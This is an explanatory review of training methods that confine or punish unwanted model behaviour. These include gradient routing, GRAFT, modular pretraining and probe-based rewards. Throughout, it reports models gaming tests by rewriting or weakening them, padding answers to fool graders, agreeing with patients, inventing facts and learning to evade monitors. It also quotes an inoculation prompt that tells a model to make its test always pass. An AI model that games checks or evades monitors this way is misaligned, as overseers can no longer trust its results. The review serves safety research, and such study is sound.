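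Correcting fine-tuning concept by concept predates sparse autoencoders for language models. *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (Yang, Huang and Wei, 2023) applied the idea to image classifiers. One fine-tuned classifier recognised a bird from its head and tail, then changed its answer when a bird feeder came into view, apparently because of an association from its earlier training. The paper's method divides an image's internal representation into patches. It trains matching patches, such as the necks of two birds of one species, to resemble each other, and uses a causal adjustment to weaken misleading associations. It improved on earlier fine-tuning methods by up to 4.76%.

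### Steering memory layers to improve transfer

Deng, Chang and Chen (2025), in *InfoSteer*, changed the supervised fine-tuning of language models that write text. They wanted the models to use more of the knowledge they already had. Their method follows *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats each MLP block as a store of memories. The block's output is a weighted sum,

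$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i k_i v_i$$

where each $v_i$ is a fixed vector, the "memory", and $k_i$ is how strongly the current text calls it up. If a few coefficients are much larger than the rest, the model draws on only a few memories.

One version of InfoSteer finds the smallest coefficients in each layer during training and raises them to a multiple of the layer's average. The other adds a term to the loss that rewards a more even spread:

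$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda \sum_{\text{layers}} H(\hat{k}), \qquad H(\hat{k}) = -\sum_i \hat{k}_i \log \hat{k}_i$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the list of coefficients divided by their total. With two memories, an even split gives $H = 0.69$, and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 gives 0.33. Coefficients can be negative in the tested models, so treating them as shares is only approximate.

To test transfer, Deng and colleagues trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested on five other sets of arithmetic problems.

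| Training | GSM8K | Five other sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 85.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 65.7 | 83.7 |
| Raising small coefficients | 66.8 | 86.6 |
| Rewarding an even spread | 66.1 | 86.0 |

Plain fine-tuning improved the model's score on the kind of problem it was trained on but made it slightly worse at other kinds, while both versions of InfoSteer improved its scores on the trained kind and the others. In a separate comparison, rewarding a more even spread raised average accuracy from 72.6% to as much as 74.7%, while rewarding a less even one reduced it to 72.3%. Raising the small coefficients too far removed almost all of the benefit.

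The results of Deng and colleagues include exceptions to their claim that their methods beat plain fine-tuning on every benchmark. Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, scored 76.0% on a test of social reasoning with the coefficients raised and 79.5% with plain fine-tuning. Scores on tests of linguistic skill did not improve on average.

Better transfer also doesn't establish that a model has replaced memorised answers with a rule. The model already scored 85.3 on the other arithmetic sets before fine-tuning, so more than half of InfoSteer's advantage over plain fine-tuning came from avoiding the drop that plain fine-tuning caused. Merullo and colleagues' results offer another possible explanation. If arithmetic depends on components that few texts use, a method that makes a model use more of its stored memories could improve arithmetic without reducing memorisation.

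## Can unwanted learning be confined to parameters that are then deleted?

When Merullo and colleagues deleted the weights that seemed to hold memorised text, they also damaged the model's arithmetic. They had to estimate what each weight did after the model had been trained. Gradient routing avoids this because the developer chooses in advance which parameters will store an unwanted behaviour, lets known examples of that behaviour update only those parameters, and deletes them at the end.

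### Early experiments with routing

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method and tested it on small networks. In one experiment, they trained a language model with 303 million parameters from scratch. Whenever the next token was "California", they let the gradient in 13 layers pass through only one of the numbers in the activations. After training, that number was also closely tied to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had never routed gradients for those words.

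Once training on the routed examples has built a useful feature in one part of the model, the model also uses that feature on similar unlabelled examples, so there is less pressure to build it again elsewhere. This effect is called absorption. The method's usefulness depends on it, because a developer who could label every bad example could remove them all from the data.

Cloud and colleagues also tried routing in reinforcement learning, with an agent that moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to reach the diamond, but they could check which one it had reached only in some episodes, and the agent could tell when a check was possible. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid the ghost when they could check and to go to a nearby ghost when they couldn't. They then routed diamond episodes to one module and ghost episodes to another, and used only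 the diamond module after training. This beat the alternatives even when they could check only 1% of the squares.

These early versions noticeably damaged other abilities. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced the damage by masking the gradients of parameters instead of activations, which discards only the unwanted updates and leaves the gradient reaching earlier layers unchanged. They trained a model on Wikipedia, routed biology articles to a small group of neurons and attention heads, and deleted the group. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 350 steps of retraining, the same as for a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, needed only 50. The routed model was slightly worse on general text, by about as much as if it had trained with 5% less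 compute.

### How GRAFT divides an update

Both groups trained their networks from scratch. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapted routing to the post-training of existing language models, mainly to prevent reward hacking. Their method is called GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning. They freeze the original model and add two small groups of neurons to every MLP block:

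$$\text{output} = \text{MLP}(h) + g_R(h) + g_F(h)$$

The retain adapter, $g_R$, is meant to learn the task, and the forget adapter, $g_F$, is meant to learn the hacks. Together they add about 0.7% to the size of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Neither has any effect when training starts.

A monitor reads each answer and flags any hack it detects. Suppose the model writes six answers to one problem: an honest solution, a hack that the monitor flags, a hack that it misses, and three failures. The first three earn a reward of 1 and the failures earn 0. GRAFT calculates advantages much as GRPO does, but from each reward it subtracts the average for the unflagged answers, 0.4, instead of the average for all six, 0.5. It then divides the result by the standard deviation for all six, 0.5. The last two columns show how much of each answer's gradient reaches each adapter.

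| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Retain adapter | Forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 1.2 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Flagged hack | 1 | 1.2 | × 0 | × 2 |
| Missed hack | 1 | 1.2 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Each failure | 0 | −0.8 | × 1 | × 1 |

Both adapters are active while the model writes these answers and during backpropagation. The flagged hack has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely, but that update changes only the forget adapter. The honest solution changes both adapters. The missed hack does too, so some hacking can still enter the retain adapter.

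The new average keeps the retain adapter's training balanced, because the advantages of the five answers that update it add up to zero. With the usual average they would add up to −1, and training would push the adapter away from its answers more than towards them. Ward and colleagues found that this imbalance made the final model less stable.

GRAFT doubles the forget adapter's gradient on flagged answers because those answers change only one adapter instead of two. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged hacks about half as strongly as missed ones, and the monitor would in effect become part of the reward. The optimiser could also undo the weights (2 for the forget adapter and 0 for the other), because it rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients. GRAFT therefore measures that size as if there were no masking.

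At the end of training, the developer deletes the forget adapter and uses the model with only the retain adapter.

### Why the monitor stays out of the reward

The more common way to use a monitor is to subtract a penalty from each flagged answer's reward. With a penalty of 2, the flagged hack in the example would get a reward of −1. Under ordinary GRPO, its advantage would be −1.7, while the advantage of the hack the monitor missed would be 1.2. Training would then favour hacks that the monitor can't detect over those it can.

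With GRAFT, both hacks have an advantage of 1.2, so a hack gets no extra reward for evading the monitor. However, GRAFT does not repair the faulty reward. The missed hack still earns more than an honest failure, so the model can still learn it.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT in an environment from *Countdown-Code* (2026). The model gets a few numbers, such as 44, 19 and 35, and has to reach a target, such as 98, by arithmetic, using each number once. It returns a solution file and a test file that checks the solution. It earns full reward if its solution passes the test it returned, so it can cheat by editing the test.

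The model can replace the test with one that always passes, remove the check that it used each number once, or substitute an easier problem. The monitor caught every case of the first hack and no cases of the other two. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model to try hacks more consistently, which gave it a starting hack rate of 4.7%.

Without any defence, the model replaced the test in most of its answers, and two of three runs collapsed. With a reward penalty, it stopped replacing the test but removed the check on the numbers in about 26% of answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who could see only the reward and the monitor's flags would have picked a penalised model that hacked 28% of the time as the best alternative to GRAFT.

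GRAFT brought the hack rate down to 1.6%. Before the deletion, the same models had replaced the test in up to 38% of answers. The researchers also measured honest skill, using a version of the task in which hacking is impossible. The solve rate rose by roughly 16 points over the starting model, about as much as with the best alternatives. (Their separate comparison of GRAFT with and without the extra anchor training described below gives figures of 60.2% and 79.2%, a rise of 19 points.)

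Routing accounts for most of the reduction in hacking. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on every answer and then deleted one, the model solved as many problems but still hacked about 22% of the time.

This experiment is a weaker test of missed hacks than it may seem, because during GRAFT training the model never took up the two kinds of hack that the monitor couldn't detect, even with both adapters on. The deletion therefore had only the detected kind to remove.

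### Comparison with inoculation and steering

In the same environment, inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced hacking without eliminating it, and the model solved fewer problems with either method than with GRAFT. The researchers tried several inoculation prompts, including "Always redefine verify_solution in test.py to return True unconditionally", and reported results for the strongest one. But they didn't tune the learning rate for inoculation as they did for GRAFT and steering, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

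In a second version of the environment, where hacking could earn a reward on only half of the prompts, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both hacking and honest solving. All the methods reached similar solve rates, because the model could learn the real task from the other half of the prompts. Inoculation is also much simpler to use. According to Riché and colleagues, it cut the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning.

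The method most similar to GRAFT is Riché and colleagues' inoculation adapter, which needs a separate set of examples of the unwanted trait and stays fixed once the main training starts. GRAFT's forget adapter instead learns from hacks as the monitor flags them, so it can adjust if the model's hacks change during training.

The forget adapter also learned more than one specific hack. Ward and colleagues tested the trained models on LeetCode programming problems with an editable test. With both adapters on, the models hacked in 39.6% of cases, compared with 11.5% for the starting model, mostly by copying the expected answers into their code, which isn't possible in the arithmetic task. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%. But this transfer depended on prompts resembling the training prompts. In four of five variants with less similar prompts, the forget adapter hardly raised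 hacking, and deleting it lowered the models' scores by 3 to 7 points, evidently because it had also learned some useful skill.

### Six small environments

To test GRAFT with other rewards and other blind spots, the researchers trained SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, in six toy environments. In one, the model answers simple questions such as "What color is a banana?" A correct answer earns 1 point, and on questions about colour, each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" adds 0.1. The monitor detects all of these words except "indeed", so "A banana is indeed yellow" earns 1.1 points without being flagged.

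A reward penalty taught the model to say "indeed" consistently. In all six environments, reward penalties and removing flagged answers from training both nearly eliminated the detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones. Models trained with GRAFT hacked less than those trained with any other method and still did better than the starting model on the real tasks, though the penalised models often outperformed them on those tasks.

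GRAFT also did better than a penalty when the monitor missed detectable hacks at random, and it often reduced hacking substantially even when the monitor flagged only 10% of them. Random gaps are relatively harmless because the flagged answers still include every detectable kind of hack, but a systematic gap can be much worse. In an environment about addition, the monitor originally caught "indeed" and missed the other three words. When Ward and colleagues made it catch those three and miss "indeed", the GRAFT-trained model hacked about 60% of the time. The same reversal did little harm in two other environments, where the monitor could still detect a substantial share of the hacks.

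GRAFT failed in a different way on a sorting task. On some prompts, the model could earn reward by copying the list unsorted, and in one version of the task these prompts were hard to distinguish from the others. The model copied every list, so there were no sorted lists for training to reinforce. Routing can't fix this because it doesn't change which answers earn reward. A penalty did slightly better because it encouraged the model to try sorting.

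### Fine-tuning a larger model

Ward and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B with supervised fine-tuning on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained reward hacking, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. The labelled recordings changed only the forget adapter, and nearly all the others changed both adapters.

The researchers tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt telling it to look for ways to cheat the checks. With the prompt, the GRAFT-trained model never hacked. The original model and a model trained on data with every hack removed each hacked in roughly 30% of tasks. Without routing, the rate was about 80%. GRAFT also solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on the filtered data.

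This is encouraging because inoculation can leave a trait that appears only in response to a trigger, and a direct request to cheat is an obvious trigger to try. But the model was also ignoring its instructions, which a developer might not want. Without the prompt, models trained with nearly every method hacked in fewer than about 5% of tasks, and training both adapters without routing produced more honest solutions than GRAFT did. The researchers trained only one model for each method, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

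Surprisingly, GRAFT hacked less than a model trained on no hacks. One speculative explanation is overshoot, as with preventative steering. The retain adapter may learn to offset the forget adapter on the honest recordings, and this offset would remain after the forget adapter is deleted.

### Why missed hacks can disappear too

Training on missed hacks updates the retain adapter, so it isn't obvious why the final model rarely uses them. Ward and colleagues propose three reasons, which could all apply.

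In reinforcement learning, a model that already earns full reward with a detected hack has little to gain from finding another. This fits the arithmetic task, where the undetectable hacks never became established. It can't explain the fine-tuning result, because the recordings were fixed in advance. It also doesn't explain the toy environments where the model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training.

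The forget adapter may also act as an inoculation. If it has learned from flagged hacks to make hacking in general more likely, the full model already assigns a higher probability to the missed hacks, so they cause smaller updates. But GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter in the fine-tuning experiment, so a fixed inoculation probably doesn't explain all of GRAFT's benefit.

The remaining possibility is absorption. Suppose a neuron contributes $ab$ to the output, where $a$ is its activity and $b$ is its output weight. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$. If flagged hacks have raised $b$ to 2 for a neuron in the forget adapter, and $b$ is only 0.2 for a similar neuron in the retain adapter, a missed hack produces a gradient ten times as large for the forget neuron's activity. The update then mostly strengthens what the forget adapter has already learned.

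This may be why the design of the adapters matters. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA add-ons separated the behaviours less well than added neurons. Two LoRA add-ons change the same weight matrix, giving $W + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2$. If each could represent any change, the two gradients would always be equal:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_2}$$

An unflagged answer would then change both by the same amount, whatever the flagged answers had taught one of them.

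Direct evidence for absorption is mixed. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text mostly changed the parameters set aside for Spanish, even with the masks switched off. The remaining parameters learned only as much from about 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000. Ward and colleagues looked for a similar separation of gradients in their toy environments and did not clearly find one.

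### The anchor environment and the cost

Both adapters are on during most of GRAFT's training, so that training doesn't directly test how well the model works without the forget adapter. GRAFT therefore mixes in some training with only the retain adapter on, in what Ward and colleagues call an anchor environment. For Qwen3-8B, this was a set of LeetCode problems with no opportunity to hack, and the model produced 64 answers to them for every 1,024 on the main task.

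In that experiment the anchor made no significant difference. GRAFT without it had a hack rate of 0.4% and solved 77.8% of problems. The extra LeetCode training therefore can't explain GRAFT's lead over the other methods. In the toy environments, however, the anchor was essential. Without it, performance on the real task fell to nearly zero in two of the six environments and below the starting model's level in another.

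A developer may struggle to find an environment that is both similar to the main task and free of hacks. In the toy experiments, the researchers used the same environment for the main task and the anchor, and penalised flagged answers in the anchor, so the retain adapter had some training against the monitor. In a further test, they used only prompts on which hacking earned nothing. GRAFT's final models did not hack even with 16 ordinary answers for each anchor answer, but some of their improvement at the real task may have come from the anchor training.

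The method needs about as much computation per answer as ordinary training with adapters of the same size, although a simple implementation needs separate passes for the different masks. In some toy environments, hacking in the final model fell only after the reward had stopped rising, so those runs had to continue for longer. The larger drawback is that the model loses skill, because honest answers also update the forget adapter and deleting that adapter removes whatever it learned from them.

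The researchers chose environments where penalties were known to fail, and in reinforcement learning they used simple programs as monitors. They don't know how often penalties fail this way in practice, or how GRAFT would work with a language model as the monitor. They suggest that a developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

### Routing during the original training

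GRAFT can delete only what the model learned during adapter training, not knowledge the frozen model already had. To make that earlier knowledge deletable, a developer would have to route it into removable parameters during the original training.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to confine what a model learned about each of four subjects to a separate module. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a stand-in for specialised code, the programming language Lisp. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vetted laboratory and delete it for everyone else. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as leaving its subject out of the training data. One training run produced five versions of the model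 with a fifth of the compute needed to train them separately.

GRAM had its clearest advantage when half of the data had no labels. After a subject's module was deleted, the model predicted text on that subject about as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training. Models trained on filtered data did about as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through, because the filter had missed the unlabelled text. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but haven't tested that explanation directly.

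A commenter on Roland and colleagues' forum post asked whether such deletion would still help once models can work out missing knowledge themselves. The reply was that working it out would take extra computation, and that a company running the model could watch for a user supplying large amounts of virology text.

The method is still at the research stage, and Roland and colleagues say Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. They don't yet know how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, or whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules.

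## Can a model's own representations supply the reward?

Gradient routing keeps a monitor's verdict out of the reward, but a developer can instead make a reading of the model's internals the main part of the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire did this to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that a language model states as fact. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). The "features" are the readings of trained probes, not units of a sparse autoencoder.

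### Why a probe can be a cheap judge

Reinforcement learning suits arithmetic and code because a program can check the answers with almost no effort. Factual claims take more work to check, because a person or a model with web search has to look each one up. Gemma-3-12B, the Google model in this experiment, made about 64 checkable claims in each long answer, and 17 or 18 of them were false.

If a model's activations already contain information about whether a claim is doubtful, a probe can read it without a web search. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, suggests three reasons why a model might state a claim that it represents as doubtful. The model may be unsure whether the task calls for the truth, since it has also learned to write fiction. Earlier post-training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers because checking facts was too expensive. Or the parts of the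 network that assess a fact may be poorly connected to the parts that choose the words. The experiment doesn't test these guesses.

The probe also may not be measuring the model's doubt about the particular claim. It could do fairly well by learning that some kinds of claim, such as exact citations, are often false. It would still be useful as a judge, but its accuracy would be weaker evidence that the model "knew" it was wrong.

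### Following one false claim through training

To train the probes, the researchers had Gemma answer about 21,000 prompts on subjects such as law, medicine and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out about 5 million claims, checked each twice with web search, and labelled 23% false. Gemma then wrote replies to the false claims, and Gemini graded about 660,000 replies that tried to correct or withdraw a false claim. The probes learned to predict Gemini's labels and grades. They are small networks that combine activations from many tokens, which makes them more complex than a single weighted sum.

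Suppose Gemma writes that Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1909. (She won it in 1911.) Training then goes through five steps.

1. One probe marks where the claim begins and ends.
2. Another estimates the probability that the claim is false, and flags it if the probability is at least 0.7.
3. In a separate context, a prompt presents the text as a student's work and explains that a grader has flagged this claim. The model in training writes 32 replies, each of which keeps, retracts or corrects the claim.
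4. A frozen copy of Gemma processes each finished reply. A probe on the copy's activations estimates the probability that the reply deals with the error properly. Corrections and retractions have separate probes.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model, comparing each reply's reward with the average for the 32.

It is easier to retract a claim than to correct it, so a retraction earns less. If its probe gives a probability $p$, the reward is

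$$r = 0.65\,(p - \lambda)$$

with $p - \lambda$ kept between 0.1 and 0.95. The number $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises when retractions make up more than 40% of the corrections and retractions. Here are four possible replies with invented scores and $\lambda = 0.1$. The published rules give rewards only for corrections and retractions, so the table assumes that keeping the claim earns nothing.

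| Reply | Probe's score | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She won it in 1911." | 0.85 | 0.85 | +0.47 |
| "She won it in 1913." | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.23 |
| "I'm not sure of the year, so please check it." | 0.90 | 0.52 | +0.14 |
| Keeps the claim | – | 0 | −0.38 |

The frozen Gemma also judges each reply in words. A vague reply earns 0 and an unreadable one −0.2.

After 60 of the 360 training steps, the model correctly retracted about half of the false claims that the probes caught and corrected fewer than 3%. By the end of training, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%.

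### Why the reward probe runs on a frozen copy

Let $h^0(x, y)$ be the frozen copy's activations when it processes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$. The probe's score is a function of these activations alone:

$$s = f\big(h^0(x, y)\big)$$

The parameters in training don't appear in this formula, so the model can raise its score only by writing something different.

A frozen probe that still reads the changing model would not have this effect. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the activations of models trained this way soon shifted so that the probe no longer detected the unwanted behaviour, though the models still showed it.

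*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can evade a probe. It can shift the representations the probe reads, or it can exploit mistakes the probe already makes. Using a frozen copy prevents only the first. The model could still learn to write bad corrections that the probe rates highly, although the checks that replies are readable and specific limit this somewhat.

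### What the 58% reduction consists of

Prasad and colleagues report that hallucinations fell by 58% on 999 test prompts. To get this figure, they kept the probes running after training. Whenever the probes flagged a claim, the model wrote 32 replies. A majority vote decided whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and the reward probes picked the best reply of that kind. The system inserted this reply after the claim, and the model continued from there.

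| | False claims per answer | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model by itself | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With replies inserted in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After crediting successful replies | 7.4 | 13 points |

For each answer, the last row subtracts about 3.1 false claims that a reply corrected or properly retracted, and adds 0.9 true claims that a reply wrongly disputed. The corrected and retracted claims stay in the text, so a reader still sees about 9.6 false claims per answer, including those 3.1.

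Only the 10 points come from the trained model by itself. Without the probes, it would make 15.8 false claims per answer instead of 17.5. Training rewarded only the short replies, so this improvement in the original answers is a side benefit.

The 35 points come from the effect of each inserted reply on the rest of the answer. After a correction, the model is less likely to build on the mistake and may also be more careful about later claims. Much of this benefit doesn't require training. With the same probes and one inserted reply per flag, the original Gemma had about 31% fewer hallucinations. The trained model had about 57% fewer with one reply per flag, so training accounts for a little under half of the reduction.

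Training changed the model's ordinary writing only slightly. On the original model's answers, the average divergence between the original and trained models' next-token probabilities was 0.013 on true claims and 0.017 on false ones, with wide variation. Training changed the model's responses to flags far more. With one reply per flag and nothing inserted in the text, the share of caught false claims that the model corrected or properly retracted rose from 17% to 52%.

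### Missed claims and false alarms

With replies inserted in the text, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false (the precision), and the probes flagged 56% of all false claims (the recall). Without inserted replies, precision was 88% and recall was 61%. Most of the 7.4 hallucinations left per answer are false claims that the probes missed (about 4.2). Another 2.3 are false claims that the probes flagged but the reply didn't resolve, and 0.9 are true claims that a reply wrongly disputed.

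The trained model almost never kept a true claim that had been wrongly flagged, while the original Gemma kept roughly 29% to 44% of them. This would make sense if keeping a flagged claim earns no reward in training. The trained model's replies often begin with "actually, let me check that", but it seems to have learned to treat a flag as proof of an error.

Some replies therefore made the answer worse. In an answer about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case, the model had invented details about the businessman involved. Its retraction suggested that the case didn't exist. In another answer, it corrected a detail of a different case, then wrote that it had never heard of it, and kept alternating between discussing the case and withdrawing what it had written. About 3% of answers went wrong in this way.

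### Side effects

A model can reduce its false claims by making fewer claims, but the trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. With replies inserted, the average fell to 59.1, too small a drop to explain most of the improvement. When Gemini compared the two models' answers without inserted replies, it chose the trained model's 50.9% of the time.

Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by no more than a point. The score on the tenth, a broad knowledge test called MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Goodfire describes the results as showing no degradation, but this drop deserves some attention because the aim is to make the model more accurate. The MATH result is hard to interpret because the original Gemma scored only 23.3 in this set-up, compared with 83.8 in Google's own report, so the test probably didn't measure its full ability.

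### Cost and alternatives

Prasad and colleagues put the cost of computing rewards for the first 300 steps at $3,818. They estimate that Gemini's web searches alone would have cost

$$32{,}768 \text{ replies} \times 300 \text{ steps} \times \$0.035 = \$344{,}064$$

which is about 90 times as much. (Goodfire's summary gives an even lower figure for the probes, about $2,500 for 360 steps.)

The $3,818 excludes the cost of labelling the probes' training data. At the same price per search, grading the 660,000 replies would have cost about $23,000, which would cut the probes' cost advantage from 90 times to about 13 times. Checking the 5 million claims in batches of ten would add roughly $35,000, but a developer who used Gemini as the judge would still need a way to find false claims. Labelling is a one-time cost, so the probes' advantage grows with longer training.

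Using Gemma's written grades instead of probes would avoid the need for labels, but it worked much less well. The researchers sampled 256 replies to each flagged claim from the original model, then selected one using either the probes or Gemma's written grades. The replies chosen by the probes resolved 34% of the caught false claims, compared with 22% for those chosen by Gemma's grades. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written grades made the model hallucinate more. This supports the idea that the activations contain information missing from Gemma's written grades. However, the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of Gemini's grades, while Gemma was given only a prompt.

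Supervised fine-tuning on the data used to train the two reward probes also did worse. In a single run, it reduced hallucinations by 39% with replies inserted in the text, but the model did not improve without them.

A developer might also try steering the model along the direction a probe finds. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested this on seven models and found that steering along directions that detect false claims doesn't reliably correct those claims. RLFR avoids this problem because it uses probes only to rank replies the model has already written.

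Prasad and colleagues argue that a small probe has less room to learn a wrong rule than an ordinary reward model and needs fewer examples, because it uses concepts the model has already formed. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't include the most informative comparison, which would be an ordinary reward model trained on the same grades. Without it, it is unclear how much of the success comes from reading the model's internals and how much from having so many good labels.

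### Do the probes still work on the trained model?

The reward probes read only the frozen copy during training. Afterwards, the researchers used them to choose among 32 replies by reading either the frozen copy or the trained model. The chosen replies resolved 55.5% of caught false claims when the probes read the frozen copy and 55.3% when they read the trained model. A developer can therefore discard the frozen copy after training and run one model instead of two. The probes that find false claims also worked about as well after training, catching 61% of them in the trained model's answers compared with 62% in the original model's.

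Goodfire's McGrath called it surprising that a probe could still detect hallucinations after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The 360 training steps covered about 12 million replies, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and evidently left the representations the probes rely on largely intact.

But training didn't reward the model for changing those representations, because its own activations couldn't affect the reward, so the result doesn't show that the probes would have kept working if they had read the changing model throughout training. The ranking test is also not very sensitive. A single reply with no ranking resolved 52% of caught claims, so even a badly damaged ranking might have lowered the result by only about three points.

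A probe can also keep ranking examples well while its scores drift. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes models that reinforcement learning had damaged. A probe fitted to the original model still scored derivable problems higher than underivable ones 92% to 99% of the time. But its average score for underivable problems had moved to the wrong side of the original cutoff, so it would have labelled many of them derivable. Goodfire's flags probably didn't have this problem, since they remained fairly precise at the fixed cutoff of 0.7. The ranking test alone couldn't have ruled out such drift in the reward probes.

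### One grader for training and testing

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the probes' training data and also judged whether the final model's claims were false and its replies adequate. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of bad correction, the probes will learn to reward it, the model will learn to write it, and the evaluation will count it as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 random examples by hand, with their own web searches, but they don't report how often they disagreed with Gemini.

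Some successes are also more modest than the label "fixed" suggests. In one medical answer, the model illustrated severe blood loss with an invented collision at a particular motorway exit. Its reply replaced the collision with general causes of blood loss. Gemini reasonably counted this as fixed, although the model had removed a wrong fact without supplying the correct one. Adding a grader from another company would make the 58% figure more convincing.

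### Applying the idea to other behaviours

No group outside Goodfire appears to have repeated the hallucination experiment. The closest extension comes from Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, who used a similar probe on a frozen copy to reduce padded reasoning, in which a model settles on an answer and then keeps reasoning for show. (They contrast their method with RLFR on the grounds that it reads a frozen model, but RLFR's reward probes do too.)

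They labelled the training data without an outside judge, by stopping the model after each step of its reasoning and asking for an immediate answer. The model could have stopped at the first step that gave the right answer, so they labelled every later step as padding. During reinforcement learning, a reasoning text with a high average padding score received no reward, even if its answer was right.

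On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the share of answers classed as padded by the probe fell from 26.7% with ordinary training to 7.6% when the probe was used in training. A length penalty raised the share to 37.4%, so the probe's effect did not come only from favouring short answers. The probe is not used after training, so the improvement is in the model itself.

Parekh and Goyal also used judges that had no access to the probe's scores. GPT-4.1 rated 73% of the new model's answers as free of padding, compared with 49% after ordinary training. But when a judge compared pairs of answers, it rated the ordinary model's answer as more padded in only 57% of cases. At the end of training, the new model also solved only 18.3% of the test problems, compared with 21.4% for the ordinary model, although with 131 problems this difference could be chance. On two of the three other tasks,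 padding was already below 2% with ordinary training, and on the third it fell only from 52.7% to 46.8%. Each condition had a single training run.

Representations can also supply a reward without a probe. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) uses a separate network to compute features of the model's text and of a reference text, and gives the model a higher reward when the features match. This requires good reference answers, but nobody has to name the concept they want.

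Other attempts failed even though the internal signal looked informative. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* took sparse-autoencoder features from a robot's control network and used them to choose among possible actions. The chosen actions scored much higher on the features than random choices did, but the robot didn't succeed at its tasks more often. *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, a student project by Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), built a probe that almost perfectly separated right from wrong arithmetic solutions in a small Qwen model. When they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

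## What happens when a probe is used to punish bad behaviour in reinforcement learning?

Goodfire rewarded good replies using hallucination probes that ran on a frozen copy of the model. A developer can instead run a probe on the model being trained and subtract a penalty whenever the probe detects cheating. This takes little extra compute because the model already produces the activations as it writes. But models can learn to evade a monitor that affects their reward, so whether a penalty helps depends on its design.

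In the broadest test so far, Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three environments, each with a loophole that the model learned to exploit without prompting or preparation.

| Environment | What earns reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | The model can define its own version of the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer | A wrong answer earns 0.5 if it agrees with the patient's own suggestion |
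| Biographies | Accuracy, detail and quality | Detail counts double, and the model inflates it with invented facts |

They ran every experiment with ten random seeds and tried two kinds of monitor. One was a probe on the model's own activations, trained on data from elsewhere, such as general examples of deception. The other was a judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, which read only the answers.

Simple penalties mostly failed to prevent reward hacking. In the coding environment, a flagged answer lost 3 points, as many as a correct answer gained, but most runs still ended in reward hacking. By the end of training, models trained with the judge solved only slightly more problems honestly than at the start, and models trained with the probe solved slightly fewer.

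### When an honest attempt pays better

Part of the failure comes down to arithmetic. Suppose a monitor is right about 90% of answers and makes its mistakes at random. A hack earns 3.5 points, or 0.5 if the monitor flags it, so on average it is worth

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

When hacking began to spread, the model could solve about 35% of the problems. An honest attempt earns 3.5 if it succeeds and 0.5 if it fails, and the monitor wrongly penalises one attempt in ten:

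$$0.35 \times 3.5 + 0.65 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

With this monitor, honest attempts pay better. The same sum works for any monitor. If it flags a share $R$ of hacks and a share $F$ of honest answers, and the model solves a share $p$ of the problems, a hack is worth $3.5 - 3R$ and an honest attempt $0.5 + 3p - 3F$. Honesty then pays better when

$$R - F > 1 - p$$

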